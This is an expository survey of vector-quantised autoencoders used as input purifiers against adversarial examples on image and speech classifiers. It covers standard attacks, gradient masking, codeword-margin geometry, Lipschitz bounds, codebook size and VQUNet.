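# Vector-quantised autoencoders as input purifiers against adversarial examples

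## Adversarial examples, purification and the vector-quantised autoencoder

A vector-quantised autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input, such as an image or a stretch of speech, into a short list of entries from a finite learned table, then rebuilds the input using only that list. Researchers designed it for compression and for generating new images and sounds. Some have since used it as a filter in front of a classifier, so that the classifier receives only the rebuilt version of each image. If the list keeps what determines the label and loses the small changes an attacker made, the classifier should again label the image correctly. How often that happens depends on how the autoencoder rounds its encoding to table entries and on how much the attacker knows about the filter.

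### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an image $x'$ as adversarial for $x$ if the distance between the two is small and $c(x') \neq c^*(x)$, where $c$ is the classifier's prediction and $c^*$ the true label. In a well-known example from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed how the image classifier GoogLeNet classified a panda photograph by shifting its pixel values by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

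They attribute this to many tiny changes adding up. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum $w^\top x$ of $n$ input values, with weights of average size $m$. An attacker who may change each value by at most $\epsilon$ can increase the sum by $\epsilon m n$ by moving each value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With weights averaging 0.01 in size and a change of 0.007 per value, the sum moves by about 10.5, although no single pixel has visibly changed. Random noise of the same size does far less damage because its contributions mostly cancel.

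The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$ (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make, and the number means little until one knows the norm that measures it. The two common norms are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The L-infinity norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any one value, and the L2 norm is its ordinary Euclidean length. One perturbation can be larger than another under one norm and smaller under the other. If an attacker shifts all 3,072 values of a 32-by-32 colour image by 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1, the L-infinity norm is 0.031 and the L2 norm is about 1.7. If the attacker instead switches a single value from 0 to 1, both norms are 1. L2 figures from different papers often can't be compared directly, because some papers divide L2 distances by the number of pixels, as Athalye and his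 co-authors do.

Most attacks follow the gradient of the classifier's loss $L$, which is large when the classifier is wrong. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights and $y$ for the true label. That was enough, at $\epsilon = 0.25$, to give a simple classifier an error rate of 99.9% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller length $\alpha$ and pulls the result back inside the budget each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

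$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big),$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $\Pi$ the projection back onto it. For an L-infinity budget the projection simply clips each value to within $\epsilon$ of the original. The attacker usually starts from a random point inside the budget. When Mądry's group started PGD from 100,000 random points around single images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. The conjecture presupposes gradients that carry information about the loss, and a quantiser takes those away.

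Two other attacks are common in this literature. Both search for a small perturbation that makes the classifier wrong, whereas FGSM and PGD try to increase the classifier's loss using a perturbation with a fixed limit on its size. The Carlini-Wagner attack (Carlini and Wagner, 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*) minimises $\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$, the size of the perturbation plus a weighted penalty that falls to zero once the classifier gives the wrong answer. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) treats the decision boundary as flat near the current image, takes the shortest L2 step across it, and repeats until the label changes.

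Clean accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier gets right without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it gets right under a specified attack. Testing against an attack gives only an upper bound on robustness. A classifier with 80% robust accuracy under FGSM could still fall to zero under a better attack.

### Purifying the input

One defence, adversarial training, changes the classifier by generating adversarial examples during training and teaching it to label them correctly. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy this way against their strongest attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Purification instead transforms the input with a purifier $g$ before passing it to the original classifier $f$, so the defended system computes $f(g(x))$. The purifier should leave ordinary inputs nearly unchanged, $g(x) \approx x$.

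In *Defense-GAN*, Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) give three practical reasons to use a purifier: it works with any classifier, the classifier needs no retraining if the purifier is good enough, and the defender doesn't have to guess which attack will be used. They say adversarial training works less well when the attacker uses a different method from the one used in training.

The first learned purifiers encoded the input as real numbers. In *MagNet* (2017), Meng and Chen assumed that ordinary images lie on a manifold, a thin curved region in the space of all possible images, and that adversarial examples mostly lie off it. An autoencoder trained to reproduce ordinary images should then move a slightly displaced image back towards the manifold. Their system has a detector, which rejects inputs that the autoencoder reproduces badly, and a "reformer", which passes the rest through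 an autoencoder before they reach the classifier. They acknowledged that the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded every time when they ran it on the reformer itself. The defence therefore relied on keeping the choice of autoencoder secret. The defender trains several and picks one at random.

Keeping the autoencoders secret did not protect MagNet. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) trained 32 autoencoders of their own and searched for perturbations that fooled all of them. These perturbations also fooled the defender's autoencoders, to which the attackers had no access, in 99% of cases on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The attack required somewhat larger perturbations, with a mean L2 distance of 2.25 against 1.64 on MNIST. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) cites evidence that, even when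 the attacker is unaware of MagNet, the defence is less effective against perturbations with a small L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes).

In the same short paper, Carlini and Wagner attacked APE-GAN, a purifier that consists of a trained image generator. The adversarial examples were on average a distance of 4.3 from the clean images before purification and 5.8 after, so the purifier had made the perturbations larger.

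Defense-GAN replaces the autoencoder with a search. Its generator $G$, one half of a generative adversarial network (GAN), turns a short vector $z$ into an image. Given an input $x$, the defender runs gradient descent from several random starts to look for the $z$ that minimises $\|G(z) - x\|_2^2$, then passes $G(z)$ to the classifier. This is slow, and two later systems went back to a single pass through an autoencoder, this time a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE's encoder outputs a probability distribution over latent vectors, and its decoder turns a sample from that distribution into an image.

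Li and Ji (2018), in *Defense-VAE*, trained a VAE to turn adversarial images into their clean versions. Average accuracy under three attacks rose from 7.56% to 94.90% on MNIST, but only from 5.39% to 44.27% on CIFAR-10. Defense-VAE processed 1,000 images in 9 seconds, while Defense-GAN took 442. Because it was trained on attacks, its accuracy again depended on guessing which ones it would face. When Li and Ji left the Carlini-Wagner attack out of training, accuracy under that attack fell from 87% to 43% for one classifier of clothing images. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2019), in *PuVAE*, used no adversarial examples in training. Their VAE takes a class label as an extra input. It reconstructs the image once for every class, and the reconstruction closest to the input goes to the classifier. In their tests, PuVAE ran about 130 times faster than Defense-GAN, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between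 32% and 36% under four attacks. Both groups made their attacks against the classifier and added the purifier afterwards, so their results don't measure accuracy against an attacker who takes the VAE into account.

### The vector-quantised autoencoder

In all these purifiers, the description of the image can vary continuously, so a small change to the input can survive as a small change to the description. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced a discrete description, which cannot change by small amounts, for generation rather than defence.

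Their encoder turns an image into a grid of positions, each holding a vector $z_e(x)$ of $D$ numbers. The model also has a codebook, a learned list of $K$ vectors $e_1, \dots, e_K$ of the same length, called codewords. At each position the quantiser replaces the encoder's vector with the nearest codeword:

$$k = \arg\min_j \|z_e(x) - e_j\|_2, \qquad z_q(x) = e_k.$$

The decoder then rebuilds the image from the grid of codewords alone, so the quantiser forms a discrete bottleneck. A perturbation can affect the reconstruction only if it causes a code flip, which is a change in the codeword chosen at some position. The distance a vector can move before its code flips is called its codeword margin, and this depends on where the vector lies relative to the codewords.

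The bottleneck is narrow. Picking one of 128 codewords takes 7 bits, since $2^7 = 128$, so an 8-by-8 grid carries $64 \times 7 = 448$ bits. A 32-by-32 colour image stored at 8 bits per value takes 24,576 bits, about 55 times as many. Van den Oord and his co-authors compressed 128-by-128-pixel photographs from 393,216 bits to 9,216, using a 32-by-32 grid and 512 codewords, and the reconstructions looked only slightly blurrier than the originals. A 448-bit code can still take $2^{448}$ values, about $10^{135}$, and nothing guarantees that the classifier labels every corresponding reconstruction correctly.

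A vector-quantised autoencoder may discard an adversarial perturbation because the perturbation resembles the kind of detail the model tends to lose. "Neural Discrete Representation Learning", which introduced the model, argues that it uses its capacity mainly for features that span many pixels or many moments of sound, and little for noise and imperceptible local detail. When speech was compressed 64-fold, the reconstruction kept the words but changed the waveform and intonation. Unlike noise, however, an adversarial perturbation is chosen for its effect on a network, and the encoder is also a network, so the perturbation may affect it too.

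Training minimises a loss with three terms:

$$L = -\log p(x \mid z_q(x)) \;+\; \|\mathrm{sg}[z_e(x)] - e\|_2^2 \;+\; \beta\,\|z_e(x) - \mathrm{sg}[e]\|_2^2.$$

The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ leaves a value unchanged but treats it as a constant in gradient calculations, so each term adjusts only some parts of the model. The first term, the reconstruction loss, trains the decoder and the encoder. (The 2017 paper prints it without the minus sign. *Unsupervised acoustic unit discovery for speech synthesis using discrete latent-variable neural networks* (2019) gives it as a negative log-likelihood, which amounts to a squared error if the output distribution is Gaussian.) The second, the codebook loss, pulls the chosen codeword towards the encoder's vector. Many implementations drop this term and set each codeword to a running average of the vectors assigned to it, since, as *Generative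 Models* (2026) puts it, a codeword "should lie at the centroid" of those vectors. The third, the commitment loss, keeps the encoder's vectors near their codewords. Its weight $\beta$ was 0.25 in the original experiments, and values from 0.1 to 2.0 made no difference to the results.

A VAE normally has a further loss term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which penalises the encoder for deviating from a fixed prior distribution over latent vectors. Here the encoder puts all its probability on one codeword and the prior gives all $K$ codewords equal probability, so the divergence always equals $\log K$ and does not affect training. The model retains little that is variational, and the same input always yields the same codes.

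The reconstruction loss has to reach the encoder, but the nearest-codeword choice in between has no useful derivative. Training therefore uses the straight-through gradient, which copies the gradient at the decoder's input directly to the encoder's output on the backward pass, as if the quantiser were the identity. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes the resulting estimates as biased "but effective nevertheless". The copy is a fair approximation only while the encoder's output is close to its codeword, and *Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator* (2023) gives keeping them close as the purpose of the commitment loss. An attacker can use the same method, because a gradient good enough to train the encoder may also be good enough to attack it.

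### Attacks that ignore the purifier and attacks that go through it

"Attacking a purified classifier" can mean two different tests. In a classifier-only attack, also called "oblivious" or "non-adaptive", the attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that makes $L(f(x+\delta), y)$ large, and the experimenter adds the purifier only when testing the result. In a full-pipeline attack, the attacker treats the purifier and classifier as one system and looks for a $\delta$ that makes $L(f(g(x+\delta)), y)$ large. The usual labels are a poor guide to which attack an experiment used, since "white-box" sometimes means that the attacker knows everything and sometimes only that the attacker knows the classifier. A classifier-only attack tests whether perturbations made for the classifier alone still work when the purifier is added, but an attacker who knows or suspects that a purifier is there has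 no reason to use only this kind of attack.

The full-pipeline attack is difficult against a vector-quantised purifier because the quantiser is piecewise constant, mapping every vector in a codeword's region to the same output. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, note that the quantiser's gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere. By the chain rule, the gradient at the input is then also zero, so FGSM leaves the input unchanged and PGD stays at its starting point.

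A zero gradient is no protection. With a codebook of two codewords, 0 and 1, encoder outputs of 0.40 and 0.41 both round to 0, so the gradient is exactly zero. Yet a change of 0.11 moves the output from 0.40 to 0.51, which rounds to 1. A harmful input therefore exists nearby, but the gradient gives no direction towards it. Apparent robustness of this kind is called gradient masking, and *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) stresses that successful perturbations remain and are only harder to find.

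Athalye and colleagues listed several signs of obfuscated gradients: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks fail, attacks without gradient access outperform attacks with it, a larger perturbation budget doesn't increase the success rate, and an unlimited budget doesn't reduce accuracy to zero. Defense-GAN showed the last of these signs in its original evaluation. With no limit on the perturbation, the Carlini-Wagner attack through the unrolled search fooled the most vulnerable model only 30% of the time.

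Their remedy for missing gradients is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence forwards, so the loss is the true one, and substitutes a differentiable stand-in when computing gradients. For a purifier with $g(x) \approx x$ the simplest stand-in is the identity, which gives

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

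The attacker purifies the current image, computes the classifier's gradient at the purified image, and applies that gradient to the unpurified one. This makes each step slightly inaccurate, so the attack needs more steps. The forward pass must still use the real defence. When Athalye's group used the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes, the attack failed completely on one defence and was many times weaker on another. With a vector-quantised autoencoder, the attacker can also get a more accurate gradient by differentiating the encoder and decoder exactly and using the straight-through gradient only for the quantiser.

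Randomness calls for a different remedy. If the defence transforms the input by a random draw $t$ from a distribution $T$, the gradient for one draw says little about the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) targets the average loss over all draws. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so at each step the attacker makes $k$ fresh draws $t_1, \dots, t_k$ and follows

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x L\big(f(t_i(x)), y\big).$$

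Expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over random draws, used ten draws per step to reduce a defence that randomly switches off network units to 0% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.031. A plain vector-quantised autoencoder is deterministic, so EOT matters mainly where a designer adds noise or picks codewords at random.

The group tried these methods on nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the attacks broke six of them completely and one partly. Several of the defences are similar to a codebook. Bit-depth reduction rounds pixel values to fewer levels, and BPDA with the identity as stand-in defeated both it and JPEG compression. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with ones and zeros that record which thresholds the value exceeds. Its designers' own attack on the discrete code left 50% accuracy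 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, but BPDA left only 1% at half that budget. The accuracy of PixelDefend, a purifier that moves an image towards more probable ones under a generative model, fell from a reported 46% to 9%.

Defense-GAN kept the highest accuracy under attack, 55% on MNIST, but partly by accident. The attackers found adversarial images that its generator could produce, at about one and a half times the distortion needed to fool an undefended classifier. A perfect search for the generator's closest match would have returned these images unchanged, but the actual search was imprecise and its errors happened to spoil the attack. A codebook purifier could have the same weakness, since the classifier may still get an image wrong even if the decoder can build it from codewords.

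BPDA is only as strong as the stand-in it uses. The identity function carries no information about where the borders between codewords lie. In tests on speech recognisers, Prescott and colleagues found that attacks using the identity can overstate the robustness of a quantised purifier compared with attacks using soft assignment, which blends codewords according to their distance.

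## When rounding to the nearest codeword cancels a perturbation, and when it enlarges one

Simple geometry gives the codeword margin, the distance an encoder's vector can move before its code changes. Working out how far the encoder moves the vector when an attacker changes the image is much harder, and most of the uncertainty about these purifiers comes from not knowing that distance.

### The codeword margin

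Suppose an encoder's vector $z$ lies at distance $d_1$ from its nearest codeword $e_1$ and at distance $d_2$ from another codeword $e_2$. A perturbation of the image shifts the vector by $s$. The quantiser still picks $e_1$ over $e_2$ as long as

$$\|z+s-e_1\|_2^2 < \|z+s-e_2\|_2^2.$$

Expanding both squares and cancelling the terms they share leaves

$$2\,s^\top(e_2-e_1) < d_2^2 - d_1^2.$$

For a shift of a given length, the left side is largest when the shift points in the direction from $e_1$ to $e_2$, and it then equals $2\|s\|_2\|e_2-e_1\|_2$. So no shift can replace $e_1$ with $e_2$ while

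$$\|s\|_2 < \frac{d_2^2-d_1^2}{2\,\|e_2-e_1\|_2}.$$

The right side is the distance from $z$ to the flat border halfway between the two codewords. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) uses the same formula for classifiers that store a few example vectors per class and give each input the label of the nearest one. *Variational Inference with Latent Space Quantization for Adversarial Resilience* (2019) has a related theorem about flipped bits in binary codes.

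If the codewords are $e_1 = (0,0)$ and $e_2 = (2,0)$, the vector $z = (0.4, 0)$ is at distances $d_1 = 0.4$ and $d_2 = 1.6$ from them, and the margin is $(2.56 - 0.16)/4 = 0.6$. A shift of 0.5 towards $e_2$ moves $z$ to $(0.9, 0)$, which still rounds to $(0,0)$, so the decoder receives the same input as it would without the attack. A shift of 0.7 moves $z$ to $(1.1, 0)$, which rounds to $(2,0)$, so the decoder's input changes by 2, compared with 0.7 in an autoencoder without a quantiser.

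With more than two codewords, the margin is the smallest value of the formula over all the alternatives, which the second-nearest codeword doesn't always give. For example, a third codeword at $(0, 1.5)$ would be 1.55 from $z$, slightly closer than $e_2$, but its border would be farther away, at 0.75, so $e_2$ would still set the margin.

An older and simpler bound, $(d_2 - d_1)/2$, also guarantees that the code stays the same, but Voráček and Hein prove that the border formula always gives a radius at least as large. This follows because $d_2^2 - d_1^2 = (d_2-d_1)(d_2+d_1)$, and $d_1 + d_2$ is at least the distance between the codewords. The two bounds are equal in the example because $z$ lies on the line between $e_1$ and $e_2$. If $z$ were at $(0.4, 1)$ instead, with only those two codewords, the simple bound would give 0.40, while the border would still be 0.6 away.

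### Why rounding can make things worse

The size of the jump in the decoder's input depends on the spacing of the codewords, while the shift needed to cause it depends on how close the vector already was to the border. If $z$ had started at $(0.99, 0)$, a shift of 0.02 would have caused the same jump of 2, which is a hundred times as large as the shift.

Rounding to the nearest codeword removes small perturbations only to the extent that the encoder's outputs cluster near the codewords. If codewords are spaced 2 apart along a line and outputs are spread evenly between them, a shift of 0.2 carries one output in ten across a border, and each of those changes by 2 after rounding. The average change is 0.2, the same as without rounding, but the mean squared change is 0.4 instead of 0.04, because rounding replaces many small changes with a few large ones. If every output lay within 0.4 of its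 codeword, the same shift would not change any of the rounded values. The commitment loss encourages such clustering, but it is an average over training images, so it does not guarantee that the output at a particular position in a particular image lies near a codeword.

A similar effect appears in networks that save memory and computing time by rounding their internal values to evenly spaced levels, without a codebook. *Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) compared the first-layer activations of clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images, with and without rounding to 3 bits. Rounding brought the two sets of activations closer together when the perturbation budget was small, and pushed them further apart once the budget exceeded about 3 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. Deeper layers amplified the perturbation, so even a small change to the image could grow large enough for rounding to enlarge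 it further. Under FGSM with a budget of 8, accuracy was 39.3% for the full-precision network, 30.2% for the 5-bit version and 14.1% for the 3-bit version, although 3-bit rounding had reduced clean accuracy by only two points.

### From the image to the latent vector

The margin limits the shift of the encoder's output, whereas the attacker's budget limits the change to the image. The Lipschitz constant connects them. An encoder has Lipschitz constant $L$ if it never stretches the distance between two inputs by more than a factor of $L$:

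$$\|z_e(x+\delta) - z_e(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2.$$

A position with margin $m$ therefore keeps the same code under every perturbation with an L2 norm below $m/L$. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (2021) states this rule for a different kind of latent classifier. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) proves it for any classifier placed on top of an encoder.

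The rule is hard for an encoder to satisfy. On a 32-by-32 colour image, an L-infinity budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, allows an L2 change of up to 1.74. A margin of 0.6 is then certain to hold only if $L$ is below $0.6/1.74 \approx 0.35$, so the encoder would have to shrink every distance to about a third. The requirement is looser if each latent vector depends on only part of the image. For a vector computed from an 8-by-8 patch, which has 192 colour values, the largest L2 change is 0.43, so a constant below 1.38 is enough.

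Only the ratio of the margin to $L$ matters, so neither wide codeword spacing nor a small Lipschitz constant means much on its own. Dividing the encoder's outputs and the codebook by ten, for example, reduces $L$ and every margin tenfold, so the quantiser makes the same choices as before. Khan and colleagues make the same point about their own training method.

The Lipschitz constant is also hard to compute. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for a two-layer network, which in practice rules out an efficient exact method. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) instead bounds it from below by the largest gradient found on real data and from above by the product of the layers' constants. Only the upper bound can support a guarantee, and it grows quickly with depth. For ten layers that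 each stretch distances by at most 1.5, it is about 58.

One can try to lower the constant during training. Khan's group added random noise to each training image and penalised the network whenever its output moved by more than 0.032 times the size of the noise. On MNIST, the average ratio of output change to noise was 0.028. The resulting classifier, which assigns each image to the nearest stored prototype, kept about 53% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.20, whereas the accuracy of every version without the penalty had collapsed by then. On CIFAR-10, the average ratio was 0.081, and 95% of the sampled pairs exceeded the limit. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed a mean L2 change of only 0.194 on CIFAR-10, with or without the penalty.

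Even 0.081 is an average over random directions, so the worst direction is bound to exceed it. If the encoder were linear and mapped 3,072 pixel values to 64 numbers, as theirs does, it would have to stretch perturbations in some direction by at least seven times the average.

Image tokenizers, which turn pictures into codewords for larger models to read, provide the clearest sign that the encoder matters as much as the codebook. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) retrained only the encoder of the TiTok tokenizer and left its 8,192 codewords unchanged. They trained the new encoder to give an attacked image nearly the same output as the original encoder gave the clean one. They then tested a classifier that reads the codes directly, on photographs from ten easy classes, using the straight-through gradient to attack the whole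 system. With the original encoder, the quantiser gave almost no protection, and accuracy was 2.6% at an attack budget of 2/255. Retraining the encoder raised this to 69.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.6% to 89.6%.

Lin and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about rounded activations. When they penalised stretching in each layer, rounding to anything from 1 to 5 bits slightly improved accuracy under FGSM, from 49.1% at full precision to between 49.8% and 51.8%. FGSM is a weak attack, so these figures are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of how safe the networks were.

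### Many positions, one attacker

An image has many positions where a perturbation can flip the code. Suppose the chance of a flip is 1% at each position, and that the positions are independent. With an 8-by-8 grid, the chance that no code flips is $0.99^{64}$, or about 53%. With a 32-by-32 grid, the size van den Oord and colleagues used for photographs, it is $0.99^{1024}$, or about one in 30,000, and an image has about ten flips on average. For half of all images to have no flips on the larger grid, the chance at each position would have to be below 0.07%.

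Positions are not independent, because neighbouring vectors depend on overlapping parts of the image. Flips therefore probably come in clusters, so more images have no flips than calculated. But the calculation also assumes a random perturbation, and an attacker chooses the perturbation deliberately.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) showed in *Robustness of classifiers* that if a boundary is nearly flat and the input has $d$ values, a perturbation in a random direction must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the best-aimed one to cross it. This is because typically only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of a random perturbation's length points towards the boundary. For a 32-by-32 colour image, the factor is about 55. An attacker who can choose the direction only within a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the best possible one. Borders between codewords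 are exactly flat in the latent space, but the encoder makes them curved in image space, so how well the $\sqrt{d}$ factor applies there depends on how strongly they curve.

The norm used for the attack budget also matters. Under an L2 budget, a larger perturbation at one position leaves less for the others. An L-infinity budget applies to each pixel separately, so an attacker can perturb every position as much as the budget allows, at least where the positions depend on different pixels.

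### An early version of the condition, tested with noise

An early use of this kind of argument comes from medical imaging. Santhirasekaram, Kori and colleagues (2022), in *Vector Quantisation for Robust Segmentation*, placed a quantiser with 1,024 codewords in the middle of a UNet, a standard network for outlining organs in scans. Their network, VQ-UNet, isn't a purifier, since its decoder draws the outline directly instead of rebuilding the scan. They defined a radius $r$ as half the distance from a codeword to its nearest neighbour, averaged over the codebook, and argued that a perturbation $\delta$ cannot affect the quantiser's output while

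$$\|\delta^\top \nabla_x z_e(x)\|_2 < r.$$

The left side approximates the encoder's shift, assuming the encoder is roughly linear near $x$. The right side is the margin of a vector exactly on an average codeword. In the example with codewords at 0 and 2, $r$ would be 1, although the vector at 0.4 had a margin of only 0.6. The condition is therefore too loose for any vector displaced from its codeword towards a neighbouring one.

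It also assumes that codewords are evenly spaced, and the group tested this on their own codewords. Across five sets of scans, the radius $r$ ranged from 0.001 to 0.015, and its standard deviation was larger than its mean in every set. They concluded that a single radius would not work and that each codeword needs its own.

They then added random noise to the scans and measured the Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap with the correct outline to 1 for a perfect match.

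| Scans | Network | No noise | 30% Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT | UNet | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Abdominal CT | VQ-UNet | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Prostate MRI | UNet | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Prostate MRI | VQ-UNet | 0.82 | 0.80 |

On chest X-rays, VQ-UNet went from 0.97 to 0.96. In both comparisons in the table, the quantised network lost 0.01 less than the plain one, a small difference given standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.08 in the scores at 30% noise. Most of VQ-UNet's lead existed without noise. It did better on scans from a different hospital. After training on prostate scans from Nijmegen, VQ-UNet scored 0.71 on scans from Boston and the plain UNet scored 0.62.

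The group also reported that noise hardly changed VQ-UNet's latent features, whose variance was at most 0.0003, compared with about 0.5 for the UNet. These figures are hard to compare because variance depends on the scale of the features, which may differ between the two networks. Noise could also bypass the quantiser, since a UNet has skip connections that carry unrounded features from the encoder to the decoder.

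None of this measures robustness to an attacker, and the group left adversarial perturbations to future work. Random noise is a much weaker test. A chest X-ray of 512 by 512 pixels has 262,144 values, so by Fawzi's estimate a random perturbation would need to be about 512 times the length of the shortest adversarial one to cross a nearly flat decision boundary. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) shows that a classifier can withstand large random perturbations and still fail under small adversarial ones. It adds that the number of random trials needed to find this weakness may grow exponentially with the number of input values.

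### Flips that do no harm

A flipped code can make an attack succeed only if the decoder turns the new codeword into a different image and the classifier responds to the difference. When two codewords are very close together, the border between them is close to both, so codes flip easily, but the decoder receives nearly the same vector either way. Small changes at many positions can still add up. If ten positions each jump by 2, the decoder's input moves by $2\sqrt{10} \approx 6.3$.

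Bhagwatkar and colleagues counted how many codes changed under attack in TiTok, which describes each image with 128 codes. Their attack pushed the encoder's output as far as possible from its clean value, without using the label or the codebook. At budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, the attacks that fooled the model reading the codes changed between 123 and 127 codes on average, and those that failed changed between 77 and 126. The number of changed codes is therefore a poor measure of damage, at least for a codebook of this size, where many codewords may be close substitutes.

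They also tested the decoded image, which is what a classifier behind a purifier would receive. They attacked a second tokenizer, UniTok, with perturbations designed to make a classifier reading its codes choose a particular wrong label. This fooled the classifier, but in the examples they show, the decoder's reconstruction still looked like the original and received the correct label. When they instead moved the encoder's output towards that of a different image, the reconstruction began to resemble that image and the classifier got it wrong. The decoder can evidently filter out some flips, but the first attack was not designed to get through the decoder, so this test does not show how an attack on the whole chain would have fared.

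### Codebook size, grid size and collapse

A designer can widen the margins by using fewer codewords. If the encoder's outputs fill $d$ dimensions, the width of each codeword's region shrinks roughly as $K^{-1/d}$, where $K$ is the number of codewords. Going from 64 codewords to 1,024 therefore cuts the width by about 75% when $d = 2$, but by only about 4% when $d = 64$. A smaller codebook also loses more detail. With a single codeword, no perturbation could change the output, but the classifier would receive the same picture for every input.

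Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Alignment Tax*, calls this a "double bind" and measured it on simulated physical systems. A small network read signals that Raju had converted into codes, and Raju compared its internal representations of clean and slightly noisy signals. The reconstruction error fell steadily as the codebook grew, from 0.098 with 32 codewords to 0.00014 with 1,024. The distortion caused by noise was lowest with 64 codewords, at 0.073, and rose to 0.105 with 1,024. (Raju also fits the distortion to $1/\log K$, which is odd, since that curve falls as $K$ grows.)

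The result may not carry over to purifiers. A larger codebook makes flips more frequent but also smaller, because neighbouring codewords are closer together. Raju's network received the codes as unordered labels, so a flip to a near neighbour could change its input as much as a flip to a distant codeword. A purifier's decoder receives the codeword vectors themselves, so smaller flips change its input less. As the codebook grows without limit, the purifier becomes an ordinary autoencoder, which has no rounding step to cancel or enlarge perturbations.

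Small codebooks don't always work best in tests of actual defences either. In *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (2026), codebooks of 128 or more generally worked better for radio signals. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) finds that the size has to suit each control task. Prescott and colleagues varied a related setting for speech, the number of quantisers applied one after another.

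Grid size involves a similar tradeoff. If each position has a 1% chance of flipping, 85% of images would have no flips with a 4-by-4 grid, compared with 53% with an 8-by-8 grid. But each code in the smaller grid would have to describe four times as much of the image. An 8-by-8 grid with a 128-entry codebook carries 448 bits. To carry the same number, a 4-by-4 grid would need 28 bits per position, which requires a codebook of about 268 million entries.

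Codebooks of that size wouldn't work as intended anyway, because of codebook collapse, in which the quantiser chooses the same few codewords almost every time. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026) notes that collapse can be especially severe in large codebooks. *Generalized Radius and Integrated Codebook Transforms for Differentiable Vector Quantization* (2026) compared sizes from 1,024 to 65,536 and found that, as the codebook grew, reconstructions from three existing methods soon stopped improving and the share of codewords in use dropped sharply.

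When a codebook collapses, its nominal size is a poor guide to its margins. A purifier that uses only 50 of its 1,024 codewords has regions about as wide as those of a purifier with 50, at least in the part of the latent space where ordinary images fall. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) points out that the share of codewords in use can also mislead, because it counts a codeword chosen once the same as one chosen constantly. The paper adds perplexity, which measures how evenly the quantiser uses the codebook. If one of 128 codewords is chosen 90% of the time and the others share the rest equally, all 128 are in use but the perplexity is only about 2.2.

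Idle codewords may also pose a risk. The decoder has rarely or never received them in training, so if an attacker can push a vector into one of their regions, the reconstruction is unlikely to be sensible. Methods such as those in *Beyond Stationarity* (2026) keep nearly the whole codebook in use and improve reconstruction. In a purifier, they would remove most of these untrained regions, but they would also put more codewords in the space where ordinary images fall, bringing the borders between regions closer together.

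## VQUNet: codebooks at several scales, tested on images attacked without the purifier

VQUNet is an image purifier with several codebooks, one for each level of detail, and a training rule meant to keep them all in use. He and Singhal (2024) introduced it in *VQUNet*, a machine vision conference paper, and Zhixun He's doctoral thesis, *Defense Frameworks Against Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2024), describes it in detail. On two sets of small images, VQUNet beat three earlier purifiers and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point. The attacks in these tests did not account for the purifier, so the results cover only the easiest case for a defender.

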